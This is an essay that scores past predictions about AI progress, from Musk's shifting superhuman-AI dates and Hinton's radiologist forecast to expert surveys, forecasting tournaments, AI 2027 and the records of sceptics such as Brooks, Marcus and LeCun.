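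At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of that year, and "no later than next year", according to NDTV's *Will Have AI Smarter Than Any Human By Year End*. His new prediction implies that AI had not reached this level by the end of 2025, so the capability predicted in the 2024 forecast did not arrive on time.

On 31 August that year, Musk posted that by the end of 2027 AI would be superhuman at "anything digital", meaning any work that doesn't involve physical materials (quoted in Marcus, 2026, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*). In September he said it could outperform humans in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028, according to Mehta, in *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*.

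| Date of statement | What AI would do | Predicted date | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Be vastly smarter than humans | 2025 | Under 5 years |
| 2023 | Reach AGI | 2029 | About 6 years |
| March 2024 | Be smarter than any single human | 2025 | Up to 21 months |
| April 2024 | Be smarter than the smartest human | End of 2025, or within two years | 21–24 months |
| January 2026 | Be smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | 11–23 months |
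| August 2026 | Do anything digital at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Outperform humans in all fields | End of 2027 or 2028 | 15–27 months |

Kurzweil has kept to the same predicted date, 2029, but Musk's moved 24 to 36 months later in the 29 months between April 2024 and September 2026. Musk's targets are not identical, because "anything digital" leaves out physical work, but since 2024 he has been predicting superhuman AI in roughly one to two years.

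Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, says he offered to bet Musk a million dollars on both the April 2024 and the August 2026 forecasts and got no reply. Marcus doubts the new date because AI systems still make things up and cannot match the best human writers.

News outlets both strengthened and softened Musk's claims. NDTV changed "might" to "will" in its headline. Free Press Journal softened the August post in the summary of its article *AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End*, writing that AI would "match or exceed" people in "nearly all" kinds of digital work.

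Musk has also predicted when AI will be smarter than all of humanity combined. In 2024 he said 2029, and at Davos he said 2030 or 2031. In June 2026 he said it would take another four or five years, according to Ratnam (2026) in *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity*. Like Kurzweil's millionfold increase, this prediction can't be scored. Musk came closer to something measurable in the Tangen interview, where he compared AI's total computing power with that of all human brains. Carlsmith's range for one brain implies a total of between about 10²³ and 10²⁷ operations per second for eight billion people. Musk thought AI hardware was growing at least tenfold a year, and at tenfold a year the uncertainty about the brain alone would move the date by four years.

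### Self-driving cars

Cheddar called Musk "notoriously inaccurate" about dates, citing self-driving cars. In October 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. He allowed 14 months for the first and at most 20 for the second, about as long as he allowed for superhuman AI.

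Both forecasts were wrong because Tesla's software could not drive safely without a person ready to take over. Tesla first carried paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in June 2025. It used a small number of cars in Austin, Texas, and an employee sat in the front passenger seat of each one.

Waymo, Google's sister company, was already running driverless taxis in several American cities by then. But a working machine may still spread slowly. Waymo maps cities by hand, a method that the computer scientist Cal Newport describes as incredibly slow and costly in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*. Musk's million robotaxis were supposed to be mostly customers' existing cars, updated with new software, which would have avoided this cost if the software had worked.

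### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made his best-known prediction in Toronto in 2016, at an event Data Skeptic identifies as the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference. He said "people should stop training radiologists now" because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

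Accounts of the prediction often omit the ten-year figure, which moves the deadline from 2026 to 2021. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers that two other leading researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton and did not object.

Radiologists are still in demand on either date. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 of them in 2025, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Mayo is only one hospital, but high pay across the profession also suggests that machines are not taking over the work.

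The American College of Radiology expects the number of radiologists to keep growing until 2055, by 26% in total or less than 1% a year, according to New Savanna's *Are radiologists here to stay?* (2025). This forecast deserves the same suspicion as Hinton's, because few people can know how much image reading will need a doctor in 2055.

Hinton was closer to right about AI's ability to read images than about its replacing radiologists. In a Swedish breast-screening trial of about 80,000 women, which published its first results in 2023, radiologists with AI support found at least as many cancers as the usual two readers without it, and did 44% less reading. However, the trial tested AI working with radiologists, and on only one kind of scan.

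Part of the difficulty is that most diseases are rare. As Smithsonian Magazine explains, a test for a rare disease will produce many false positives because so many of the people tested are healthy. Suppose 50 people in 10,000 have a cancer, and a system detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. It will flag 45 people who have cancer and 995 who don't, and someone then has to find the 45 among the 1,040 flagged.

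Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice to stop training radiologists, and the advice was worse. A doctor writing in The New Republic was a third-year undergraduate when Hinton spoke and was still in the second year of residency eight years later. Because training takes so long, hospitals that had followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have been short of radiologists well into the 2030s. The doctor knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

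In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. This view is sensible, but it differs from his earlier prediction. A more efficient radiologist can read more scans, and if reading them gets cheaper, doctors may well order more.

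### Amodei and 90% of the code

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that a year from then it might be writing "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). The first prediction was for June to September 2025, and the second was for March 2026.

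Amodei did not say whose code he meant. His phrase "we are finding" could refer to Anthropic or to everyone in programming. Fortune (2025) took the prediction to cover "90% of all the code produced" and said thousands of jobs could be lost if it came true. Amodei had told his audience that programmers would become more productive while some parts of the work still needed them, though he thought AI would eventually take over those parts too.

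For code in general, the forecast was wrong. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in April 2025 that well over 30% of the code the company checked in involved engineers accepting AI suggestions. Google was developing and promoting these tools, so the share among ordinary software companies was unlikely to reach 90% by September.

The forecast was much more accurate at Anthropic. In October 2025 Amodei said it had already come true there and at some of the company's customers. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with low single digits before February 2025. Even if this falls short of "essentially all", it is a large change in fifteen months, and most people who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 would not have expected it.

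The 80% and 90% figures may not conflict, because companies can count code in different ways. Suppose that in one week a programmer writes 200 lines by hand and an AI system writes 3,000. The team merges the programmer's 200 lines and 800 of the system's into its product, and deletes the rest after using it for tests. AI wrote 80% of the merged code (800 of 1,000 lines) but 94% of all the code written that week (3,000 of 3,200). The percentage also depends on whether the team counts a line that the system wrote and the programmer corrected as AI-written.

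These shares don't measure how much work AI has taken over. The programmer in the example might have written 200 lines a week before she had AI. AI's share of the merged code would then have risen from zero to 80% while she wrote as much as before. If writing code takes up 40% of her job, a system that did all of it instantly would make her at most about 1.7 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.6). All these figures come from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can't inspect their code to check them.

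Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code failed mainly because most programmers had not reorganised their work around AI systems, though these could write a great deal of code in 2025. The forecast was also badly worded. It didn't specify whose code it meant, so it could be nearly true for one company but false for the world as a whole.

In the same talk, he made a better forecast, one that people can score in March 2029. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that in two, three or perhaps four years, AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any work a person can do remotely on a computer, including tasks that take months. At 75%, the midpoint of his range, his Brier score will be 0.06 if he is right and 0.56 if he is wrong.

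Amodei has since told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress has gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That would be a good record for forecasts several years ahead, but a forecast of three to six months could be badly wrong and still fall within that margin.

### Agents in the workforce

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, words his predictions more carefully than Musk does. On 6 January 2025, Altman (2025) wrote on his blog that "we may see the first AI agents" start work that year and make a material difference to what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as booking a trip, instead of only answering questions. Others left out the "may", as in the line "2025 is the year of AI agents", which Newport quotes from an Axios story about one of Altman's colleagues.

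Newport argues that the forecast failed everywhere except programming. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent fourteen minutes trying to choose an item from a drop-down menu on a property website. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, said the industry had been making "overpredictions" and that this would be the decade of the agent, not the year.

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2026) takes the opposite view, citing a PwC survey in which executives at 79% of companies reported using AI agents. But executives could report this even if only one department was trying one agent. Altman predicted a material change in what companies produce, which a survey about use doesn't measure. Brynjolfsson also has a professional interest in the subject as a co-founder of the company Workhelix.

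Newport has the stronger argument about 2025. The agents that worked well were mostly for programming, where a system can run its code and check whether it fails. Elsewhere, capability was at least as much of a problem as adoption, since no employer would accept an agent that takes fourteen minutes on a drop-down menu. Because Altman said "may", his forecast can't be called wrong outright. In June 2025 he wrote that the year had already seen "agents that can do real cognitive work", which is true but leaves out the harder half of his forecast.

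The same January post said that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Time gives the company's traditional definition as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". That statement gave no date, but rumours soon spread online that OpenAI was close to superintelligence. Two weeks later Altman told his followers to cut their expectations a hundredfold, as Fortune (2025) reported. In September 2024 he had forecast that superintelligence might arrive in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then would be early 2030, and five thousand would be mid-2038.

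### The research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's leaders set a deadline of September 2026 for building an AI research assistant at the level of an intern. Altman said on a livestream that this was "plausible", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the system was "not to be confused with a human who researches AI", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

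On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's evidence is mostly about how much its staff use the systems. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked. This shows heavy use but not how much the agents accomplished, since eight hours in which an agent makes no progress also count as a full working day.

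The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI had an AI system judge whether agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The definition refers to tasks of a few days, and OpenAI doesn't report how often people step in on tasks that long.

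Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and published the result. The objection is fair, but some of OpenAI's evidence suggests that the agents are of some use. Researchers now post fewer requests for technical help, and attendance has fallen at sessions that several teams held to help colleagues with experiments. One of those teams has stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

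A human intern also needs direction, and often needs help when stuck, so by that comparison OpenAI probably met its deadline. The result would be more convincing if people outside the company had chosen the tasks and graded the work. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is far more ambitious, and would be much easier to assess if it were defined in advance.

### Zuckerberg's admission

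Two months before OpenAI's announcement, Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's employees that AI agents had not advanced as quickly as he expected. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Tells Meta Employees AI Agents Are Advancing Slower Than Expected* dates the remark to 2 July 2026 and calls it a rare admission. He had reorganised the company around the technology and planned to spend up to $145 billion on infrastructure that year. The summary of The Jerusalem Post's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* quotes him as saying that Meta's bets on agents "haven't come to fruition yet".

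Zuckerberg's statement is good evidence because it was against his interest and he was not speaking to the public. It does not directly contradict OpenAI's measurements, because he was talking about the results of reorganising a whole company, while OpenAI was measuring AI researchers, who mostly write code and run experiments. An agent that is very useful to a programmer might do little for someone who sells advertising.

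At the meeting, Zuckerberg also gave a new forecast, saying the benefits might appear in three to six months, according to Free Press Journal's *Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta's AI Plans Fell Short Of Expectations*. That means between October 2026 and early January 2027. He did not say what would count as a benefit, so Meta could probably claim that the forecast came true.

### What Hawking dated

Stephen Hawking was a cosmologist who never worked on AI, but his warnings about it made headlines around the world. Most of them had no date, so they can't be proved wrong by a particular year. In December 2014, for example, he told the BBC that a fully developed AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate and that humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". In 2017 he said that AI might eventually replace people altogether (Fortune, 2017).

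At the Zeitgeist conference in London in 2015, he said that computers would overtake humans "within the next 100 years" and that people would need to make sure the computers had "goals aligned with ours", according to CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015*. This sets a limit of 2115, which is compatible with human-level AI in 2030 or in 2110.

Silicon UK's *Robots To Seize Control In 100 Years, Says Stephen Hawking* presented the limit in Hawking's prediction as a countdown, saying that humanity had "just 100 years left before the machines take over". Hawking had said that computers would overtake people in intelligence, and then discussed how to keep them under control.

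Hawking reasoned elsewhere that if computers kept doubling their speed and memory every eighteen months, they would probably overtake human intelligence at some point in the next hundred years. A century at that rate is about 67 doublings, or a factor of 10²⁰. Kurzweil's highest estimate of the computing power needed to simulate a brain was about a million times what $1,000 bought in 2020. Hawking's arithmetic would therefore have supported a much earlier date for sufficient hardware, and most of the century looks like a margin for other things that might go wrong.

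Hawking's date was cautious. Researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey a year later gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, though they put full automation of labour at 2136. Anyone who saw only the alarming headlines might have thought he expected machines to take over sooner than the researchers did.

### Forecasts that were right or too cautious

Lists of failed predictions leave out forecasts that came true. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that around 2019 he and his colleagues expected AI models to be earning billions of dollars within five years, helping people write code and talking with them like human beings. All of this happened. But he was recalling the prediction afterwards, when successes are easy to remember, so it deserves less credit than a forecast published in 2019 would.

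Company leaders have sometimes underestimated their own technology. In April 2022 Altman wrote that Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, "still is very far from being able to create a full program". In June 2025 he wrote that people had gone from being amazed that AI could create a small program to wondering when it could create a company.

In the 2022 post he also recalled that a decade earlier most people had expected AI to take over physical work first, then office work and perhaps one day creative work. He thought AI was now taking them over in the opposite order. He called predictions about AI "very difficult to make", and his remark about Copilot is a good example. It gave no deadline, but a programmer who relied on it in 2022 would have been badly prepared for the next three years.

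## How researchers, forecasters and sceptics have fared

Many of the predictions that researchers, forecasters and sceptics have made about particular tasks, test scores and products are now due, although nobody can yet score predictions of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

### Thirty-two milestones

In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, researchers estimated when 32 milestones much narrower than HLMI, from winning at poker to folding laundry, would become feasible. A milestone counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year if it chose to. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), Scott Alexander compared the researchers' dates with what had happened by mid-2023.

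The survey had two versions, and Alexander, a psychiatrist and writer, used the median answers only from the one that asked for years. Grace and colleagues had published estimates that combine both versions. The table shows some of the milestones, with the year by which researchers gave each a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Version asking for years | Both versions | Reached, according to Alexander |
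|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Answer easily searchable factual questions | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2022 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 |
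| Transcribe speech in noisy places | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 |

Alexander counted six milestones that researchers had expected too early and six too late, and saw no consistent bias. He was especially impressed by their forecast for essays, which seemed exactly right. But that success depends on which version of the question he used, and the published estimate was 2026, three years late.

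Two biases also roughly cancel out in his count. Researchers were too optimistic about robots and games. None of the milestones they expected by 2023 came early, and by the dates in his table eight of them came late or were overdue. The overdue ones were mostly games and physical work. Researchers were too pessimistic about language, speech, code and video, the kind of AI that became famous. The six milestones that came early were all in these areas, and researchers had expected all six in 2026.

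The date of the count matters too. In 2016 researchers expected machines to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, in about 2050. In 2023 Alexander could only record this as not yet reached. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. This is the company's own result, on problems that were already public, but if it holds, the researchers' date was about 25 years too late. Errors this large could only show up several years later, so an early count was bound to make the researchers look better calibrated than they were.

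### What a score of 0.21 is worth

Levermore (2023), writing for AI Impacts, assessed the same forecasts using the Brier score, on which lower is better. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, while the researchers had expected about nine. Their forecasts scored 0.21. He then tested how the score would have changed if the researchers had been more or less optimistic.

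| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| All dates 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| All dates 1.2 times further away | 0.25 |
| As the researchers gave them | 0.21 |
| All dates 1.2 times closer | 0.24 |
| All dates 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |

The researchers had the overall pace about right but were much worse at predicting which milestones would come first. A forecaster who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

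Levermore drew a more favourable conclusion because the score worsened to 0.31 when he shuffled the dates randomly among the milestones. But he tried only one shuffle. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks improved their score, but by less than he thought.

About 70% of the researchers' total penalty comes from six milestones that happened even though Levermore scored the researchers as giving them a 10% chance. His method accounts for part of this, because if researchers gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and 50% within ten, he scored them as saying 10% at five and a half years, when they would probably have given a higher figure.

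The result is also sensitive to a single judgement. Levermore marked the history essay as not yet achieved, while Alexander marked it as achieved. Changing that judgement adds (0.9² − 0.1²) ÷ 32, or 0.025, to the score, bringing it close to the 0.25 anyone would get by assigning 50% to every item.

Angry Birds shows another difficulty in scoring forecasts. Researchers expected machines to master the game sooner than almost anything else on the list, and in 2023 machines still had not. But the question was whether a leading laboratory *could* do it within a year, and these laboratories had little reason to try. Scores based on public demonstrations therefore partly reflect which tasks interest companies.

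### The same questions in 2022

AI Impacts asked about the same milestones again in the summer of 2022, and the answers were much less accurate. Alexander found that nine milestones came earlier than these researchers expected and none came on time or late. For eight of the nine, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of the milestone being reached so soon.

AI had already reached some of the milestones when researchers made their forecasts in 2022. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at poker, and all three judges who assessed the milestones agreed that it was good enough to win the World Series of Poker. The researchers expected AI to reach that level in 2027. They expected it to write simple Python programs in 2025, four years after the date Alexander gives for that milestone.

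The Python miss is more debatable than the poker one. In the question, the system is given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. A language model has usually seen thousands of sorting programs in training, so a strict judge could say that the milestone had not yet been reached.

One defence of the researchers is that they may have been confused by questions about milestones that had already been reached, because the survey was about the future. AI Impacts had kept every question from 2016 so that it could compare the answers. Alexander tested this defence with five milestones that the judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey closed. The researchers had estimated that these milestones, which were still in the future when they answered, would take four, five, five, nine and ten years.

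He suspects that researchers have a feeling for how far away a "medium-hard" problem should sound, and give about the same number of years whenever someone asks. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical predicted date for a milestone moved three years further into the future. It would have moved six years if researchers had kept answering "six years from now", and not at all if they had been forecasting a fixed date and had seen no new evidence. If he is right, the people surveyed in 2016 were partly lucky that the medium-hard problems were solved when they were.

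The 2023 survey added harder coding tasks, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave AI at least a 50% chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. That forecast already looks too cautious. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post by a safety researcher, describes AI systems completing software projects that would take people months or years, including a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. Although a system can easily check its own work on these projects, and payment software has to be secure as well as functional, few programmers in 2026 would expect the website to take another two years.

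### Generalists against specialists

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons, disease and related subjects. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that closed first.

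One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to this result and to the scores AI systems achieved on three standard tests.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
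| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On the Olympiad question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.95 and the specialists' is 0.84. One such miss proves little, because someone who gives many events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 to happen. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, though they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would learn to reason was likely to get all four wrong.

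The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. Companies have to finance and build hydrogen plants and carbon-capture machines, whereas they can improve an AI test score by training a new model.

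Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The first rule did well because many of the questions were about rare disasters that did not happen, but it would have done very badly on the AI tests. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though there was no sign that the median beat the trend rule.

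Some of the forecasters' long-range views were also inconsistent. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, reports a survey of participants after the tournament. The 23 AI specialists who answered gave a median 15% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only 5% that it would do so before 2100. The second period includes the first, so the second probability cannot be lower. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale. AI researchers were similarly inconsistent about tasks and occupations.

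### Overtaken within weeks

In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them by the end of 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

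The conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means five solved. When the experts answered, each of the four best systems had solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 brought the number solved by at least one system to five. With so few problems, a score of five is compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 58%. The median also doesn't show how much the superforecasters disagreed. A quarter of them expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

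METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI system completes half the time, has grown faster than people who follow it closely expected. Early in 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher wrote that their software forecasts for 2026 already felt "much too conservative" a month after they made them. By May the longest measured horizon had reached at least 16 hours.

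The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked its panel to forecast this measure too, as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes. The experts' answers may be difficult to score, even if they are wrong by a wide margin, because the best systems have already reached the limit of METR's current tasks.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published AI 2027 with Scott Alexander and three other colleagues. It describes, month by month, how AI systems could become superhuman programmers in March 2027, take over AI research and reach superintelligence by about the end of that year. The authors treated this as a plausible scenario, not a central forecast. Kokotajlo's own median date at publication was 2028.

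AI 2027 predicted that AI systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, by the middle of 2025. The best published scores that summer were about 75%. The forecasters graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

At 65% of the predicted pace, events that take 23 months in the scenario take 35. Superhuman programmers would then arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027. At 75%, they would arrive in about November 2027. This error is small compared with Kurzweil's or the 2016 survey's, but it covers only one year, in which the scenario's AI systems had not yet done much to speed up research. If that speed-up comes late or never, events will fall further behind the scenario.

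The authors deserve credit for reporting that they had predicted faster progress than occurred. Still, they chose which measures to include, decided how to combine them and judged the predictions that had no numbers. Kurzweil gave his own predictions grades about twice as high as his volunteers did. There is no sign of a similar gap here, but nobody can rule one out until outsiders grade the same predictions.

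The AI Futures Project has also kept changing its forecasts. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time-horizon measurements. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. The group defines an automated coder as an AI for which the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. No company is likely to face that choice, so people could disagree for years about whether an AI has met the definition.

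### Dreyfus and the chess program

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* in 1965 for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Herbert Simon had predicted that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, and Dreyfus pointed out that no program could yet play even decent amateur chess. He argued that a good player sees at once which part of the board matters, and that a program working through moves by explicit rules has nothing equivalent. In 1967 he lost to Mac Hack, a chess program written at MIT.

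AI researchers enjoyed this enormously. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965, which is a fair reading of his words. But his larger argument suggests that search by explicit rules would not take chess programs very far, and he was wrong about that. Deep Blue beat Kasparov by examining around 200 million positions a second, though Dreyfus was right that people do not play chess that way.

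Dreyfus did much better on AI as a whole. He thought that early successes with rules and symbols would not extend to ordinary language and common sense, and for decades they did not. In 1965, his doubts were a better guide than Simon's timetable to the next thirty years, though not to what machines could ever do.

### Brooks's scorecard

Rodney Brooks has scored his 2018 predictions every year, as he promised, and published the eighth scorecard in January 2026. He usually gives the earliest year in which he thinks something could happen. The table covers some of his predictions about AI and driverless cars.

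| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with limits on places, weather and hours | 2021 | Cruise began charging for night rides in San Francisco in 2022 |
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone in 2024 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open. Waymo served five metropolitan areas at the end of 2025 |
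| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Brooks counts large language models, in 2023 |
| Conversational agents with long-term context, in use | 2025 | Roughly right |

Brooks's predictions about driverless cars were far closer than Musk's. But his forecast for driverless taxis that can go anywhere in an area seems to have been eight years too late, unless one discounts Waymo's cars because remote staff sometimes help them. Brooks often stresses this help, which affects the cost of running a fleet but matters less to passengers.

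Brooks also graded himself generously on his prediction of a "next big thing" beyond deep learning, much as Kurzweil had on his own predictions. He counted large language models, which are a form of deep learning. In his favour, he had said that the next big thing would come from already published work, and the key paper on language models' design had come out in 2017.

A "no earlier than" forecast is also easier to get right than a forecast of a specific date. Someone who says a technology will not arrive before 2032 is right if it arrives that year, decades later, or never. Brooks would be just as right about the 50 cities if it took until 2029 or 2090. His record is therefore good evidence that people who expected things sooner were wrong, but it gives little indication of when those things will happen.

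### Marcus and LeCun

Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. He was mainly writing about reliability and understanding, and he set no date or test, though the title looks like a terrible forecast. He was much more specific early in 2024, when he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, price wars, no massive advance, no robust solution to made-up answers, and only modest lasting use by companies.

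Most of these predictions were right. Several companies caught up with GPT-4, prices fell sharply, and GPT-5 did not appear until August 2025. The least accurate was "no massive advance", because in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which worked through problems at length before answering. Models of this kind produced much of the progress in mathematics and coding that later surprised forecasters.

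Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They listed ten tasks, including writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, following the plot of a new film and making a Nobel-level discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even on average, so the odds can favour Marcus even if he thinks he may well lose. The coding task looks far more achievable than it did in December 2024, when they made the bet. But to reach eight, AI must also do at least one of the three hardest tasks, which are writing Pulitzer-level books, writing Oscar-level screenplays and making Nobel-level scientific discoveries.

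In January 2022, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He argued that no text explains this, so not even a "GPT-5000" would learn it. Models available by the end of that year could answer the question correctly. LeCun could reply that a right answer isn't the same as understanding, but then the example can't be used to test his claim.

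In talks from 2023 onwards he gave a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can never recover, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is right is

(1 − *e*)^*n*

If a model makes one fatal error per thousand tokens, LeCun's argument implies that it will get a 1,000-token answer right 37% of the time and a 10,000-token answer right about once in 22,000 attempts. The formula is correct, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and permanent. Models like o1 often write thousands of tokens and correct mistakes along the way. They do better on hard problems when they write more, although by LeCun's argument they should do worse.

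LeCun believes more broadly that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence and that AI needs to learn from something closer to physical experience. He could still be right. But companies keep adding images, tools and new kinds of training to language models, so if they build a human-level system, both LeCun and his critics may claim that it proves them right.

Sceptics have a poor record when they say that a particular method will never manage a particular task. They have done much better when they predicted that a technology would be unreliable or spread slowly, as Marcus did for companies' use of AI and Brooks did for driverless taxis in cities.

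### Test scores, products and general ability

Test scores are the easiest of these things to forecast, at least for a year or two, because there is usually a trend to extend. Brundage (2018), in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, gave himself a Brier score of 0.22. He did best when he could extrapolate numbers and worse when he relied on a few optimistic experts or a sense that a subject was "hot". The mistakes with LiveCodeBench Pro and the Olympiad came from expecting slower progress. If the test scores are honest, everyone can see such mistakes.

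Forecasting a product takes knowledge of more than the software. A driverless taxi company needs permits, depots, insurance and customers in every new city, and none of these gets cheaper just because the software improves. This gives people like Brooks, who has built and sold robots, an advantage over people whose experience is in training neural networks. That may explain why Geoffrey Hinton was right about image recognition but wrong about radiologists.

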